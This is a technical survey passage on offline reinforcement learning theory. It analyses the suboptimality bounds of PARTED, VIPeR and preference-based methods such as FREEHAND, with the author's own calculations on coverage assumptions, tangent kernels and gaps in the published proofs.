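Trajectory scores don't always determine the reward at each step. Suppose there is one state, two steps, and two actions, A and B. At both steps, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, so the trajectories AA, AB, BA and BB score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The same scores result if A gives 1.5 and B gives 0.5 at the first step, and A gives 0.5 and B gives −0.5 at the second, so the scores can't distinguish these rewards from the true ones. If each action at each step has its own weight, starting from zero, the regularisation term penalises the true rewards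 less because their squares add up to 2 instead of 3.

### The trajectory kernel and the penalty

For the penalty, PARTED stacks the gradient vectors from all H steps into one long vector, Φ(τ) = (g(x_1), …, g(x_H)). The inner product of two such vectors is a kernel on whole trajectories:

K_H(τ, τ′) = k(x_1, x′_1) + … + k(x_H, x′_H)

where k is the tangent kernel on single steps. In the example, with one feature for each action, the trajectory kernel counts the steps at which two trajectories took the same action. It is 1 for AA and AB. It is 0 for AB and BA, which contain the same actions at different steps.

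The matrix Σ = λI + the sum of ΦΦᵀ over the log records which combinations of steps the scores can tell apart. PARTED needs the uncertainty of one reward at one step, however, and not of a whole trajectory. Xu and colleagues therefore define a vector Φ_h(x) that has g(x) in block h and zeros everywhere else. The penalty at step h is

β₁√(Φ_h(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Φ_h(x)) + β₂√(g(x)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ g(x))

The first term is for the proxy reward. The second is for the next state's value and uses the ordinary matrix Λ_h, which is built only from the gradients at step h.

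### The bound and its dependence on the horizon

The main theorem limits the suboptimality to order H·max(β₁, β₂)/√N, plus an error that vanishes as the networks widen. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the two confidence widths are

β₁ = H√(log det(I + K_r/λ) + log(NH²))

β₂ = H√(log det(I + K_v/λ) + log(NH²𝒩))

where K_r is the trajectory-kernel matrix on the log and K_v is the step-kernel matrix, at whichever step makes the determinant largest. Only β₂ contains the covering number, because the scores are fixed labels while V̂ is an estimate. Neither width shrinks as the network widens, so PARTED does not repeat NeuraLCB's error.

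A corollary covers kernels with finitely many non-zero eigenvalues. If the trajectory kernel has D₁ of them and the step kernel has D₂, the suboptimality is at most of order

D_eff H²/√N, where D_eff = max(D₁, D₂)

D_eff is a count of eigenvalues, whereas Zhou and colleagues define the effective dimension as a ratio of logarithms. Few networks have a tangent kernel with finitely many non-zero eigenvalues. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that the tangent kernel of a ReLU network has infinitely many, because it can approximate any continuous function. The network with quadratic activation in the table has finitely many. Its tangent kernel is proportional to (x·x′)², so at any width it can represent only quadratic functions of its input, of which 210 are independent when the input has 20 dimensions.

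The horizon can matter more than the H² in the corollary suggests, because D₁ can be as large as H times D₂. In the linear case, with d known features per step, Xu and colleagues set D₁ = dH and get a bound of order dH³/√N. They compare this with dH²/√N for PEVI, which uses a reward at every step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = H = 10 the bound falls to 1 at 10^6 trajectories with per-step rewards and at 10^8 with one score per trajectory.

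Xu and colleagues attribute the extra factor of H to the reward regression, which has dH unknowns instead of d. The journal version, *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning With Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), calls the factor unavoidable. But in their own proof, the reward penalty contributes only √d·H^(5/2)/√N. The H³ comes from the covering number, through β₂. The value functions include the reward penalty, and the proof covers it as if it depended on a full dH × dH matrix. But the penalty is evaluated at a vector with one non-zero block, so it depends on only one d × d block of Σ⁻¹. By this report's own calculation, covering that block alone would reduce β₂ to order dH and the whole bound to order (dH² + √d·H^(5/2))/√N. Ren and Xie (2026) settled exactly how much statistical efficiency is lost with trajectory labels, under different assumptions.

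### An assumption that no log can satisfy

All of these bounds require a dataset that Xu and colleagues call well-explored, meaning that the average of ΦΦᵀ under the logging policy and the average of ggᵀ at each step both have a smallest eigenvalue above a positive constant. Every penalty then shrinks as 1/√N. This condition is much stronger than covering the best policy, and even a greedy learner would do well on such a dataset. The condition also appears impossible to satisfy. The calculations in the rest of this section are this reference's own.

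For ReLU networks with inputs of length 1, each gradient vector g has length at most 1, so the eigenvalues of the average of ggᵀ add up to at most 1. A network with 2m units and d inputs has 2md trained weights, and the matrix has one eigenvalue for each. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore at most 1/(2md), which goes to zero as the network widens. The proof divides by the square root of this eigenvalue, so the bound is informative only if there are more trajectories than weights, whereas the lazy regime requires more weights than trajectories. With 10,000 trajectories of ten steps, the approximation error in the corollary falls below 1 only when m reaches about 10^63. At that width, with 20-dimensional inputs, dividing by the square root multiplies the bound by at least 2 × 10^32.

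The smallest eigenvalue is zero at every width because of how PARTED initialises its networks. PARTED makes the output zero before training by giving each unit a twin with the same incoming weights and an outgoing weight of the opposite sign. If the incoming weights of both twins move by the same amount, their contributions still cancel, so the output does not change. Half of all directions in weight space therefore have no effect on the gradients' inner products with the data. Yang and colleagues use the same initialisation and note that their kernel has rank md, although the network has 2md trained weights. Their theorem does not need a positive smallest eigenvalue, so it is unaffected.

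The more serious problem arises even without neural networks. Adding a constant c to every reward at step one and subtracting c from every reward at step two leaves all the scores unchanged, as in the example with A and B. In a tabular problem, with one feature for each state and action at each step, the corresponding direction v has 1 in every entry of the first step's block, −1 in every entry of the second's, and 0 elsewhere. Every trajectory visits exactly one state-action pair per step, so Φ(τ)·v = 1 − 1 = 0. The average of ΦΦᵀ is therefore singular for every logging policy, however thoroughly it explores.

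The same holds for every linear problem that Xu and colleagues consider. They assume that the probability of each next state is linear in the features. These probabilities add up to 1, so some weight vector u gives u·φ(x) = 1 for every state and action. Placing u in the first block and −u in the second gives a direction that cannot be detected from the scores. The linear theorem therefore does not apply to any problem with two or more steps. This difficulty disappears when H = 1 because there is only one step.

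The journal version does not correct this. It puts the linear result first, keeps the same assumption, and writes the two eigenvalue constants into the denominator of the bound, so the bound is infinite when one of them is zero. Xu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the assumption amounts to full coverage. They suggest that a different penalty could relax it to partial coverage, and say they kept it to focus on the trajectory scores. But the matrix is singular because of those scores, so better coverage cannot help.

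### Restricting the assumption to a subspace

An obvious repair would be to require a positive eigenvalue only within the subspace that the trajectory features span. This would solve the twin-unit problem, because neither the gradients nor the vectors in the penalty have a component outside that subspace. It would also solve the trace problem for a kernel with a fixed, finite number of non-zero eigenvalues, but not for a ReLU network, where the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is at most one over the number of distinct state-action pairs and so goes to zero as that number grows.

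The shift between steps remains a problem, because the one-block vector lies partly outside the subspace. In a tabular problem with d state-action pairs, the inner product of Φ_1(x) with the shift direction v is 1, not 0. Along v the log adds nothing to Σ, so only λ is left there. Taking all shifts between the H steps together, the squared norm in the reward penalty is always at least

(1 − 1/H)/(dλ)

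and this does not depend on N.

In the example, d = 2 and H = 2, so with λ = 1 the norm never falls below 0.5. The linear theorem sets β₁ to a constant times H√(dH log(N/δ)). If that constant is 1, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the penalty is 6.8, while the highest possible score is 2. PARTED then clips the values of both actions to 0 at both steps, so A and B tie, and if it breaks ties in favour of B it loses the full 2 points. More data does not help, because β₁ grows with N. The penalties of A and B are almost equal, so without the clipping the learner would still choose A, but the proof would no longer give a useful bound.

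The penalty reflects real uncertainty, because the log cannot determine the reward of a single step, but this uncertainty does not affect the choice of policy. The feature vector for the whole trajectory AA is (1, 0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to v. After 10,000 coin-toss trajectories its norm is 0.017, while the two one-block norms add up to 1.0. A sound method could therefore penalise a policy's total value, although a backward pass that penalises one step at a time cannot do this directly.

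Alternatively, one could remove the shift before fitting. Setting B's second-step reward to zero leaves three unknown rewards in the example, and the smallest eigenvalue becomes 0.146. The proof should then hold for the changed algorithm, though the proxy rewards may lie outside the original range. In a tabular problem with random transitions, fixing one reward at each later step may be enough. If transitions are deterministic, so that the first action determines the next state s_2, the learner would have to fix one reward for every state it can reach, because adding any function of s_2 to the first reward and subtracting it from the second leaves every score unchanged.

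Ren and Xie avoid the problem by not requiring the individual rewards to be recoverable. They define a coefficient that compares errors in the per-step rewards with errors in the totals. For a sum of rewards, this coefficient is infinite whenever the reward class allows a shift, but their bound for summed rewards does not contain it.

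## 2023: neural value functions when the data cover only a good policy

PARTED's guarantee requires logged data that cover every direction in its feature space. In *VIPeR*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora proved a bound for neural networks that requires the data to cover only the best policy. Their algorithm, value iteration with perturbed rewards (VIPeR), builds its regression targets from a numerical reward after every step, so it cannot yet learn from preference labels, which record only which of two trajectories was better.

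VIPeR also avoids the huge gradient matrices used in PARTED and NeuraLCB, because its pessimism comes from random noise instead of a computed penalty.

### Noise instead of a penalty

Like PEVI, VIPeR works backwards from the last step. At step h it trains M copies of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, all from the same starting weights W₀. Each copy learns from the targets

r_h + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) + ξ

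where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn afresh for each logged example and each copy. Gradient descent then minimises

½ Σ (prediction − noisy target)² + (λ/2)‖W + ζ − W₀‖²

The vector ζ is also Gaussian noise, drawn once per copy, so the regulariser pulls each copy towards a different point. VIPeR takes the lowest of the M predictions as its estimate of Q_h, clips it to a fixed range, and picks the action with the highest estimate.

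Suppose every action has its own feature and λ = 1. If an action appears N times in the log, the noise gives the copies' predictions a standard deviation of σ/√(N + 1). That is 0.1σ for an action with 99 examples, 0.71σ for one with a single example, and σ for one that never appears. In the last case there are no targets to perturb, so all of the spread comes from ζ. The lowest prediction is therefore far below the average for rare actions and close to it for common ones, so using it has the effect of a penalty. For a linearised network, the standard deviation is σ√(gᵀΛ⁻¹g), which is the feature norm times σ, but the algorithm never has to calculate it.

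### How many copies are enough

A Gaussian variable falls at least one standard deviation below its mean with probability 0.159. The chance that none of M independent copies does so is 0.841^M. This has to be unlikely for all S·A state-action pairs at all H steps, so Nguyen-Tang and Arora set

M = log(HSA/δ) / log(1/0.841)

With ten steps, a million state-action pairs and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 120 copies per step, or 1,200 networks in all. With probability at least 99%, the lowest prediction is at least one standard deviation below the prediction of a noiseless fit at every step and state-action pair. If σ is at least as large as the usual confidence width, the estimate is also below the true target, apart from a small linearisation error.

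The minimum must also not be too low. In the same example, it is at most 7.1 standard deviations below the noiseless fit, again with high probability. This gap adds a factor of 1 + √(2 log(MSAH/δ)), or about 8, to the bound.

M grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs. Nguyen-Tang and Arora mention 10^82 pairs, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, for which M would be 1,133. But if the state is all the text written so far, the number of pairs grows exponentially with the length of the text. For responses of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula requires about 31,000 networks per step. For a continuous state space, it gives no finite M.

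### One group of trajectories for each step

To avoid the covering number, VIPeR divides its K trajectories into H groups of K′ = K/H trajectories and uses a different group for each step. At step h, V̂_{h+1} depends only on other groups, so the usual error bounds for a fixed function apply. The earliest trajectories go to the last step. This order keeps the argument valid even if the logging policy changed in response to earlier results.

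Splitting the data leaves each regression with only K/H examples, which makes its error larger by a factor of √H. In the earlier example with 10,000 samples, splitting them into ten groups gives an error of 0.039, compared with 0.108 with the covering number. Splitting would lose this advantage at a horizon of about 78.

For linear problems with d features, splitting removes a factor of √d from PEVI's bound but adds a factor of √H, so it helps when d is larger than H. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call the technique novel, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) traces it to two papers from 2021.

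### The two bounds

The first theorem limits the suboptimality to

σ(1 + √(2 log(MSAH/δ))) × E[Σ_h √(g_hᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ g_h)] + a term of order 1/K′

The expectation is over trajectories of the best policy, g_h is the network's initial gradient at the pair visited at step h, and Λ_h contains the gradients from that step's group. As with PEVI, only the data in the directions that the best policy uses matter. The noise level is

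σ = 1 + √λ·B + (H + 1)√(d̃ log(1 + K′/λ) + 2 + 2 log(3H/δ))

where d̃ is the largest effective dimension of any group and B limits the size of the functions that the network has to represent.

The second theorem adds the assumption that state-action coverage for the best policy is at most κ, a far weaker condition than PARTED's. The suboptimality is then at most of order

κH^{5/2} d̃/√K

The confidence width contributes a factor of H, summing the errors over the episode contributes another, and splitting the data contributes √H. One factor of √d̃ comes from σ and the other from the determinant argument used for NeuraLCB. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality before switching from the best policy to the logging policy would tighten the dependence on κ to √κ.

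The constants are large. With H = 10, κ = 2, d̃ = 5, B = 22, δ = 0.01 and a million state-action pairs, the second bound is about 1,500 for a million trajectories, although no policy can lose more than 10. The bound falls to 10 at about 60 billion trajectories.

The effective dimension may also grow with the amount of logged data. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give a worst case of K′^{(d+1)/(2d)} for d-dimensional inputs. This grows faster than √K′, so the bound would not shrink with more data. The true worst case appears to be higher. Their formula assumes that the tangent kernel's i-th eigenvalue shrinks like i^−d, but that rate applies to the degree of the spherical harmonics, and many harmonics share each degree. Counting them all gives K′^{(d−1)/d}. For d = 20 and K′ = 100,000, this is about 56,000 instead of 420, before constants. The bound is therefore useful only if the logged inputs occupy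 far fewer directions than they could.

### Completeness

Both theorems assume completeness. For every function V of the next state with values between 0 and H + 1, an infinitely wide network must be able to represent the reward plus the expected value of V, with a size limit of B. The assumption covers every such V because the V̂_{h+1} used in fitting is not known in advance. A network that could represent only the optimal value functions might be unable to fit the pessimistic estimates that the algorithm produces.

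Nguyen-Tang and Arora call the assumption mild because these networks can approximate any continuous function if B is unlimited. But B is part of σ and cannot be small. Functions in the class never exceed B/2, because only half of the random hidden units are active for any input. If V is H + 1 everywhere, the function to represent is at least H + 1, so B must be more than 2(H + 1), which is why the example above uses 22. Deterministic transitions between infinitely many states violate the assumption, as they do Yang and colleagues' version.

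Lai and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a similar assumption about general kernels. The states must lie in a unit cube, and the reward and the probability density of each next state must be smooth functions of the current state and action, with kernel norm at most 1. The reward plus the expected value of any V up to H then has norm at most H + 1. Their test problem meets a condition of this kind by adding Gaussian blur to each transition. The condition fits less naturally when transitions have little noise, as with a robot that has precise motors.

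### A gap in the proof

The theorems also need a very wide network. One condition is that the width m exceeds K′^10 (H + 1)² log(3K′H/δ), up to a constant, which comes to more than 10^53 hidden units in the example. Even that is not enough, because of an error involving the regulariser noise. (The calculation is this reference's own.)

The vector ζ needs one entry for each of the network's md weights, where d is the number of inputs. The proof bounds its length as if it had only d entries, but its length is about σ√(md). Training pulls the weights almost all the way to W₀ − ζ in directions that the data do not constrain. A typical weight therefore starts at about 1/√d and moves by about σ, which is more than 100 in the example. This movement is far too large for the lazy regime, and widening the network does not help.

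The proof suggests a repair, which is to add g(x)·ζ to each target, train with the ordinary regulariser instead of the perturbed one, and subtract g(x)·ζ from the resulting prediction. For the linearised network, this gives exactly the same prediction as perturbing the regulariser, but the trained weights stay within a distance of W₀ that does not grow with the width. The bound should then hold for the changed algorithm.

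### The experiments

Nguyen-Tang and Arora first tested a linear version of VIPeR on problems with two states, 100 actions and horizons of 20, 30, 50 and 80. A greedy learner failed to learn from the log. PEVI did better than VIPeR with fewer than about 400 trajectories, and the two performed equally well with more.

The neural tests had only one step, in which the learner chose among ten actions. Rewards came from a cosine function, an exponential function or the correct labels of MNIST digits. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. VIPeR did best on all three tasks, and the linear methods did much worse than the neural ones.

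In these tests, Nguyen-Tang and Arora also compared NeuraLCB's full gradient matrix with its diagonal approximation. The theory uses the full matrix, but it did not always do better, notably on the exponential reward. They wrote that this puts "a question mark on the empirical effectiveness of NTK-based uncertainty" in offline learning (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel). The doubt extends to the explanation of their own method, VIPeR, because its noise reproduces the same uncertainty in theory. They did not run the full matrix on MNIST, where it would have had about 2.6 × 10^11 entries.

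VIPeR's action-selection time stayed constant as the log and the network grew, while NeuraLCB's increased, even with the diagonal matrix. VIPeR has to train M networks instead of one, though they can be trained in parallel. In a test with 1,000 examples and ensembles of 1 to 200 networks, larger ensembles gave lower suboptimality, but the main comparison used at most 20 networks. With 20, the chance that at least one falls a standard deviation or more below the mean is 97% for any single pair, but the theorem requires this for all pairs at once.

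The only neural test with many steps used D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. VIPeR averaged 78.2 over 15 datasets, against 74.4 for the best of six earlier methods. The earlier methods' scores came from a previous paper. This version of VIPeR used ten value networks and an extra penalty on actions outside the log. Without the penalty, it struggled to learn any good policy, so it is hard to say how much the noise contributed. None of the experiments split the data, so they did not test the step that removes the covering number.

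### Later work

Data splitting is also used outside the neural setting. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it in a linear setting, with the same loss of a factor of H in the sample size. Lai and colleagues apply it to kernels when only some trajectories have rewards. They fit a reward model to the labelled trajectories, subtract a penalty, and use the result to label the rest. For a kernel with d non-zero eigenvalues, the term for the unlabelled trajectories is of order H^{5/2}√(d/N). This omits a factor of √d that appears in VIPeR's bound, but the factor is hidden in the constant, because they assume full coverage and the smallest eigenvalue in that assumption is at most 1/d. They also prove that no dataset can satisfy the assumption when the kernel has infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues, as a ReLU tangent kernel does.

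Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Randomized Value Functions*, implement randomised pessimism with fewer networks than the 10 to 50 they say comparable methods need. They draw several random last layers for each network and push the layers' predictions apart. Their guarantee covers only linear problems.

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ensemble with a single trained network. The standard tangent-kernel formula for an ensemble's spread assumes fixed targets. VIPeR keeps them fixed by finishing each step before starting the next, but most practical systems calculate their targets from the network they are still training. Zanger and colleagues derive a formula for that case. They train one network to reproduce a second, random network using rewards the second generates, and show that at infinite width the trained network's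 squared error matches the variance of an ensemble. On grid-world tasks, the method did as well as large ensembles. The result measures uncertainty but does not bound a policy's loss.

Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error of deep ReLU networks directly, without tangent kernels, under partial coverage and with dependent data. Their rate worsens quickly as the input dimension grows, unless the data lie near a low-dimensional set or the target functions are simple.

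Nguyen-Tang and Arora, who introduced VIPeR, also moved away from tangent kernels. Their 2024 paper, *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studies general classes of value functions, and its bound again depends on the logarithm of the covering number. In exchange, it requires only approximate completeness, and only for functions in the learner's own class. The paper also introduces a weaker measure of coverage and shows that three kinds of algorithm achieve the same bound, including one that samples value functions at random from a pessimistic distribution.

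## 2023: offline guarantees from comparisons without tangent kernels

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues and then Zhan and colleagues proved offline guarantees for logs that contain only comparisons, which VIPeR cannot use. Neither paper uses tangent kernels. Zhu and colleagues assume linear rewards, while Zhan and colleagues allow any class of reward functions of limited complexity. Both methods penalise a policy's total value instead of each step separately, which avoids the problem that kept PARTED's penalty from shrinking.

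### Linear rewards

Suppose the reward is θ*·φ(s, a), where the features φ are known and have length at most L, and the unknown weights θ* have length at most B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label's distribution depends only on θ*·x, where x is the difference between the two items' features. Maximum likelihood is therefore logistic regression on x, and how well the logged data determine θ* depends on the covariance Σ of these differences, the average of xxᵀ over the n comparisons.

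Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ f, where f = C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

Here C is a constant, d is the number of features, and the length of a vector v is √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)v), so errors count for little in directions that the log rarely compares. The number γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve, and 1/γ is the link-slope penalty. Two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB, so 1/γ = e^(2LB) + 2 + e^(−2LB). (The printed lemma has LB in place of 2LB, but its proof uses 2LB.)

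The proof bounds the error by dividing the gradient of the log-likelihood at θ* by the log-likelihood's curvature. Randomness in the labels makes this gradient of order √(d/n). The curvature is at least γ times Σ in every direction, so weights far from the best fit have a clearly lower likelihood.

A small error in this sense does not make the greedy policy good. The four-action example from the first section shows why:

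| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The log compares a₁ with a₂ n − 1 times and a₂ with a₃ once. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ depends on the first weight, whose true value is −1. The worse action, a₂, wins that comparison with probability 0.27. For large n, the fitted first weight is then almost certainly positive, so a₁ appears better than a₄ and the greedy policy loses at least 1. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.27 however long the log is, although the theorem states only 0.1. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) bounds the greedy policy's loss by twice the ordinary length of θ̂ − θ* when features have length at most 1. Here that length does not shrink as the log grows, because the first weight depends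 on one label.

The pessimistic policy maximises

(φ̄(π) − v)·θ̂ − f × √((φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄(π) − v))

where φ̄(π) is the policy's average feature vector over prompts and v is a fixed reference vector. Its loss is at most twice the penalty of the best policy. In the example, with v = 0 and negligible λ, the square root is about 1 for a₄ and √n for a₁, or 100 when n = 10,000. Since f shrinks as 1/√n, the penalty of a₄ vanishes while that of a₁ does not. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons. The weights converged in the weighted length and the greedy policy still failed, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

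The penalty averages the features before taking the length of the result, so uncertainty about different prompts can cancel. But because of this averaging, the learner can no longer choose the best action for each prompt separately.

If Λ bounds the square root for the best policy, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times Λ√(d/n). The pessimistic policy matches this rate. The lower bound uses only problems whose features and weights have length at most 1, so it does not show that the factor 1/γ is unavoidable when rewards differ more.

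For trajectories, the same analysis sums the features over all steps. It assumes that both trajectories start in the same state and that the learner knows the transition probabilities. The exponent in 1/γ becomes 2HLB. With LB = 1 and H = 10, the link-slope penalty is about 490 million.

InstructGPT's reward model was trained by splitting each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method also recovers the weights, but that maximizing the likelihood of the full ranking gives a smaller error in large samples. Their simulations with K = 4 and K = 9 show the same results.

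### FREEHAND and general reward classes

Zhan and colleagues replace the linear rewards with any class that contains the true reward function and has values between 0 and r_max. A reward can depend on the whole trajectory in any way, so a policy may need to remember everything that has happened in the episode. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps:

1. Find the reward function in the class that makes the N labels most probable.
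2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of that maximum.
3. Choose the policy that maximises its worst-case value over the remaining functions, where value means the policy's expected reward minus the expected reward of a fixed reference distribution.

The subtraction in step 3 matters because adding a constant to all rewards does not affect the labels. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are two items, a and b, and the learner can infer from the log only that r(a) − r(b) is between −0.05 and 0.35. Without a reference, the worst-case reward for each item is 0, so the learner cannot choose between them. With b as the reference, subtracting r(b) makes the worst case −0.05 for a and 0 for b, so the learner chooses b. In general, if the reference is the distribution that produced one side of the logged pairs, the learned policy does at least as well as that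 distribution, provided step 2 does not rule out the true reward.

The guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient designed for comparisons. For a reward function r and a pair of trajectories, let the error be the true reward difference minus the difference according to r. The coefficient is

C_r = the largest value, over r in the class, of (average error over target–reference pairs) / √(average squared error over logged pairs)

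or 0 if this is negative. With the reference just described, C_r² is at most the trajectory coverage of the other side of the pairs. It can be much smaller, because the class limits which errors are possible.

In the chain from the first section, the log contains pairs of coin-toss trajectories, the target always goes left, and the reference is the coin-toss policy. If rewards are sums over steps, an error at step h contributes half its size to the numerator and half its square to the average under the root. The largest ratio gives C_r² = H/2. If the class allows any function of the whole trajectory, C_r² = (2^H − 1)/2. At H = 20, the two values are 10 and about 524,000. At H = 2, the additive class gives C_r = 1, but PARTED's penalty never shrinks on the same problem.

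With known transitions, the main theorem bounds the loss against a target policy by

c × C_r κ √(log(𝒩(1/N)/δ)/N)

Here c is a constant and κ is the link-slope penalty for reward differences up to r_max. The bracketing number 𝒩(1/N) is the number of pairs of lower and upper functions, at most 1/N apart, needed to enclose every preference probability that the class can produce. It behaves like a covering number. For d linear features its logarithm is of order d log N, so the theorem recovers the linear bound up to logarithmic factors.

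To prove it, Zhan and colleagues first show that the true reward function remains after step 2 with high probability. Because step 3 uses the worst case, the loss is then at most the error of one of the remaining functions on the target. All of these functions predict the logged labels well. κ converts their errors in probability into errors in reward, and C_r bounds the error on the target in terms of the error on the logged pairs.

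If the learner does not know the transitions, it builds a second confidence set for them and plans for the worst combination. The bound gains the term

c × H r_max C_P √(log(H𝒩_P(1/N)/δ)/N)

where 𝒩_P is the bracketing number of the transition models. The coefficient C_P compares errors in the transition model one step at a time, so state-action coverage is enough to control it, even when rewards depend on the whole trajectory. The algorithm in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs the same order of labelled comparisons.

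FREEHAND is hard to run because step 3 searches over policies that depend on the whole history, and evaluating each one requires a minimisation over the remaining reward functions. Zhan and colleagues suggest adding the log-likelihood to the objective and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward, but they do not prove that this works or test it.

They also study labels that compare two actions in the same state by their long-term value under the best policy. The link-slope penalty then depends on how much one action can change that value, which may be far less than the total reward of an episode. This can avoid exponential growth with H, but the guarantee assumes that the best action is rarely almost tied with another.

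### What the lower bounds prove

Zhan and colleagues give two lower bounds for when the target is the best policy. For any C > 1 and H ≥ 2, there are problems with per-step rewards and state-action coverage at most C on which every learner has an expected loss of at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1). This bound does not depend on N, so more comparisons cannot bring the loss below it.

For C = 2 and H = 2, the hard case has one state and two actions, A and B. Half of the logged trajectories are AB and half are BA. Under one reward function, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0 at both steps, so AA is best. Under the other, the rewards are swapped, so BB is best. AB and BA have a total reward of 1 under both functions, so every label is equally likely to favor either trajectory. Any policy's losses under the two reward functions add up to 2. State-action coverage is 2 for both best policies,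 but the log never contains AA or BB, so trajectory coverage is infinite.

For larger C, the two logged trajectories have probabilities 1/C and 1 − 1/C. For longer horizons, all earlier actions are A and give zero reward. For C between 1 and 2, the episode starts in this hard state with probability C − 1 and otherwise in a state where the log contains the best trajectory.

A memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state and the step number, would not produce the log in this construction. It would choose its two actions independently, so if it chose A half the time at each step, a quarter of its trajectories would be AA. The log could come from a policy with memory, or from pooling the records of two different policies. Jia and colleagues later proved that state-action coverage is enough, up to powers of H, when one memoryless policy produced the log. *Adversarial Policy Optimization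 for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* therefore goes too far in citing the lower bound as proof that trajectory coverage is essential.

The second lower bound uses trajectory coverage. For any C > 1 and H ≥ 1, every method has an expected loss of at least a constant times min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/N)) on some problem with trajectory coverage at most C. For C ≥ 2, there is again one state. Each logged trajectory is all-A with probability 1/C and all-B otherwise. The all-A trajectory has reward 1/2 + x under one reward function and 1/2 − x under the other, while every other trajectory has reward 1/2. When x is of order √(C/N), the two reward functions cannot be reliably told apart from the labels. For C < 2, a second starting state again makes part of the problem easy.

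FREEHAND's bound matches this dependence on C and N when N is large. But A also has probability 1/C at every step, so state-action coverage is C as well. The result therefore does not show which of the two ratios determines the difficulty, and only the AB–BA construction separates them. Zhan and colleagues use an example to prove that trajectory coverage can reach C^H, but coverage in that example is infinite. The claim is still true, because the chain from the first section gives exactly C^H if the logging policy goes left with probability 1/C.

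For language models, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound that depends on coverage and dimension. The bound applies to every method that uses only preferences between responses sampled from a fixed base policy.

### Using a tangent kernel as the reward class

Neither of the 2023 papers considers tangent kernels, so the calculations below are this reference's own. Let Φ(τ) be the sum of a network's gradients at initialisation along a trajectory τ, or the stacked vector that PARTED uses, and let K be the corresponding trajectory kernel. Let the reward class be all functions w·Φ(τ) with ‖w‖ ≤ B, which is a ball in the space of functions the linearised network can represent. Adding a constant makes these rewards non-negative without changing any comparison. If the true reward is in the class, FREEHAND's theorem applies.

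The labels depend only on Φ(τ₀) − Φ(τ₁), so the kernel on compared pairs is the difference kernel:

K(τ₀, τ₀′) − K(τ₀, τ₁′) − K(τ₁, τ₀′) + K(τ₁, τ₁′)

C_r and κ keep their meaning, but log 𝒩(1/N) changes. The linear formula d log N is useless when d is the number of parameters in a network, so we need the covering number of the ball instead. The logistic curve has slope at most 1/4, so approximating every reward function to within 1/(2N) is enough.

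On N logged trajectories, the possible reward vectors form an ellipsoid, whose axes depend on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K. Counting how many small balls fill it gives, roughly,

log covering number at accuracy ε ≈ ½ log det(I + B²K/(Nε²))

The effective dimension uses the same determinant with K/λ, usually with λ near 1. An accuracy of 1/N corresponds to a far smaller value, λ = 1/(B²N), so many more eigenvalues count. The theorem also requires this accuracy on trajectories outside the log, which can only increase the number.

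For kernels whose j-th eigenvalue shrinks as j^−α, the log-determinant at λ = 1 grows as N^(1/α), but the log covering number at accuracy 1/N grows at least as N^(2/α). The table omits constants and logarithms:

| Eigenvalues | Log-determinant at λ = 1 | Log covering number at 1/N | With the best bracket width |
|---|---|---|---|
| D non-zero | D | D | D |
| Shrink as j^−2 | N^0.5 | N | N^0.5 |
| Shrink as j^−1.05 (ReLU, 20 inputs, one step) | N^0.95 | N^1.9 | N^0.66 |

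FREEHAND's squared loss is of order C_r²κ² times the third column divided by N. So as N grows, the printed bound does not shrink in the second row, and it increases in the third. Wider brackets solve this. With brackets of width ε, the proof still works if log 𝒩(ε) + Nε replaces log 𝒩(1/N). Choosing the best ε then gives the last column, provided that covering all trajectories is no harder than the ellipsoid estimate suggests.

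A shorter argument adapts the linear proof, which gets its factor d by bounding each term in the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over the eigenvalues μ of Σ by 1. Keeping the sum instead gives a bound that holds for a kernel with infinitely many features, without a covering number. If μ_j = j^−2, n = 10,000 and λ = 1/n, the sum is about 157. The sum is always at most log det(I + Σ/λ), so the usual effective dimension can replace d.

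Both routes assume an exact maximum-likelihood fit within the ball, so neither covers gradient descent. If the difference-kernel matrix on the log is non-singular, some weights reproduce every label, and scaling these weights up always raises the likelihood. Without regularisation or early stopping, training would therefore keep moving a linearised network's weights away from their starting point, and a wide network trained this way would eventually leave the lazy regime. The analyses of neural networks trained on comparisons, which began in 2024, therefore have to control the training as well as the statistical error.

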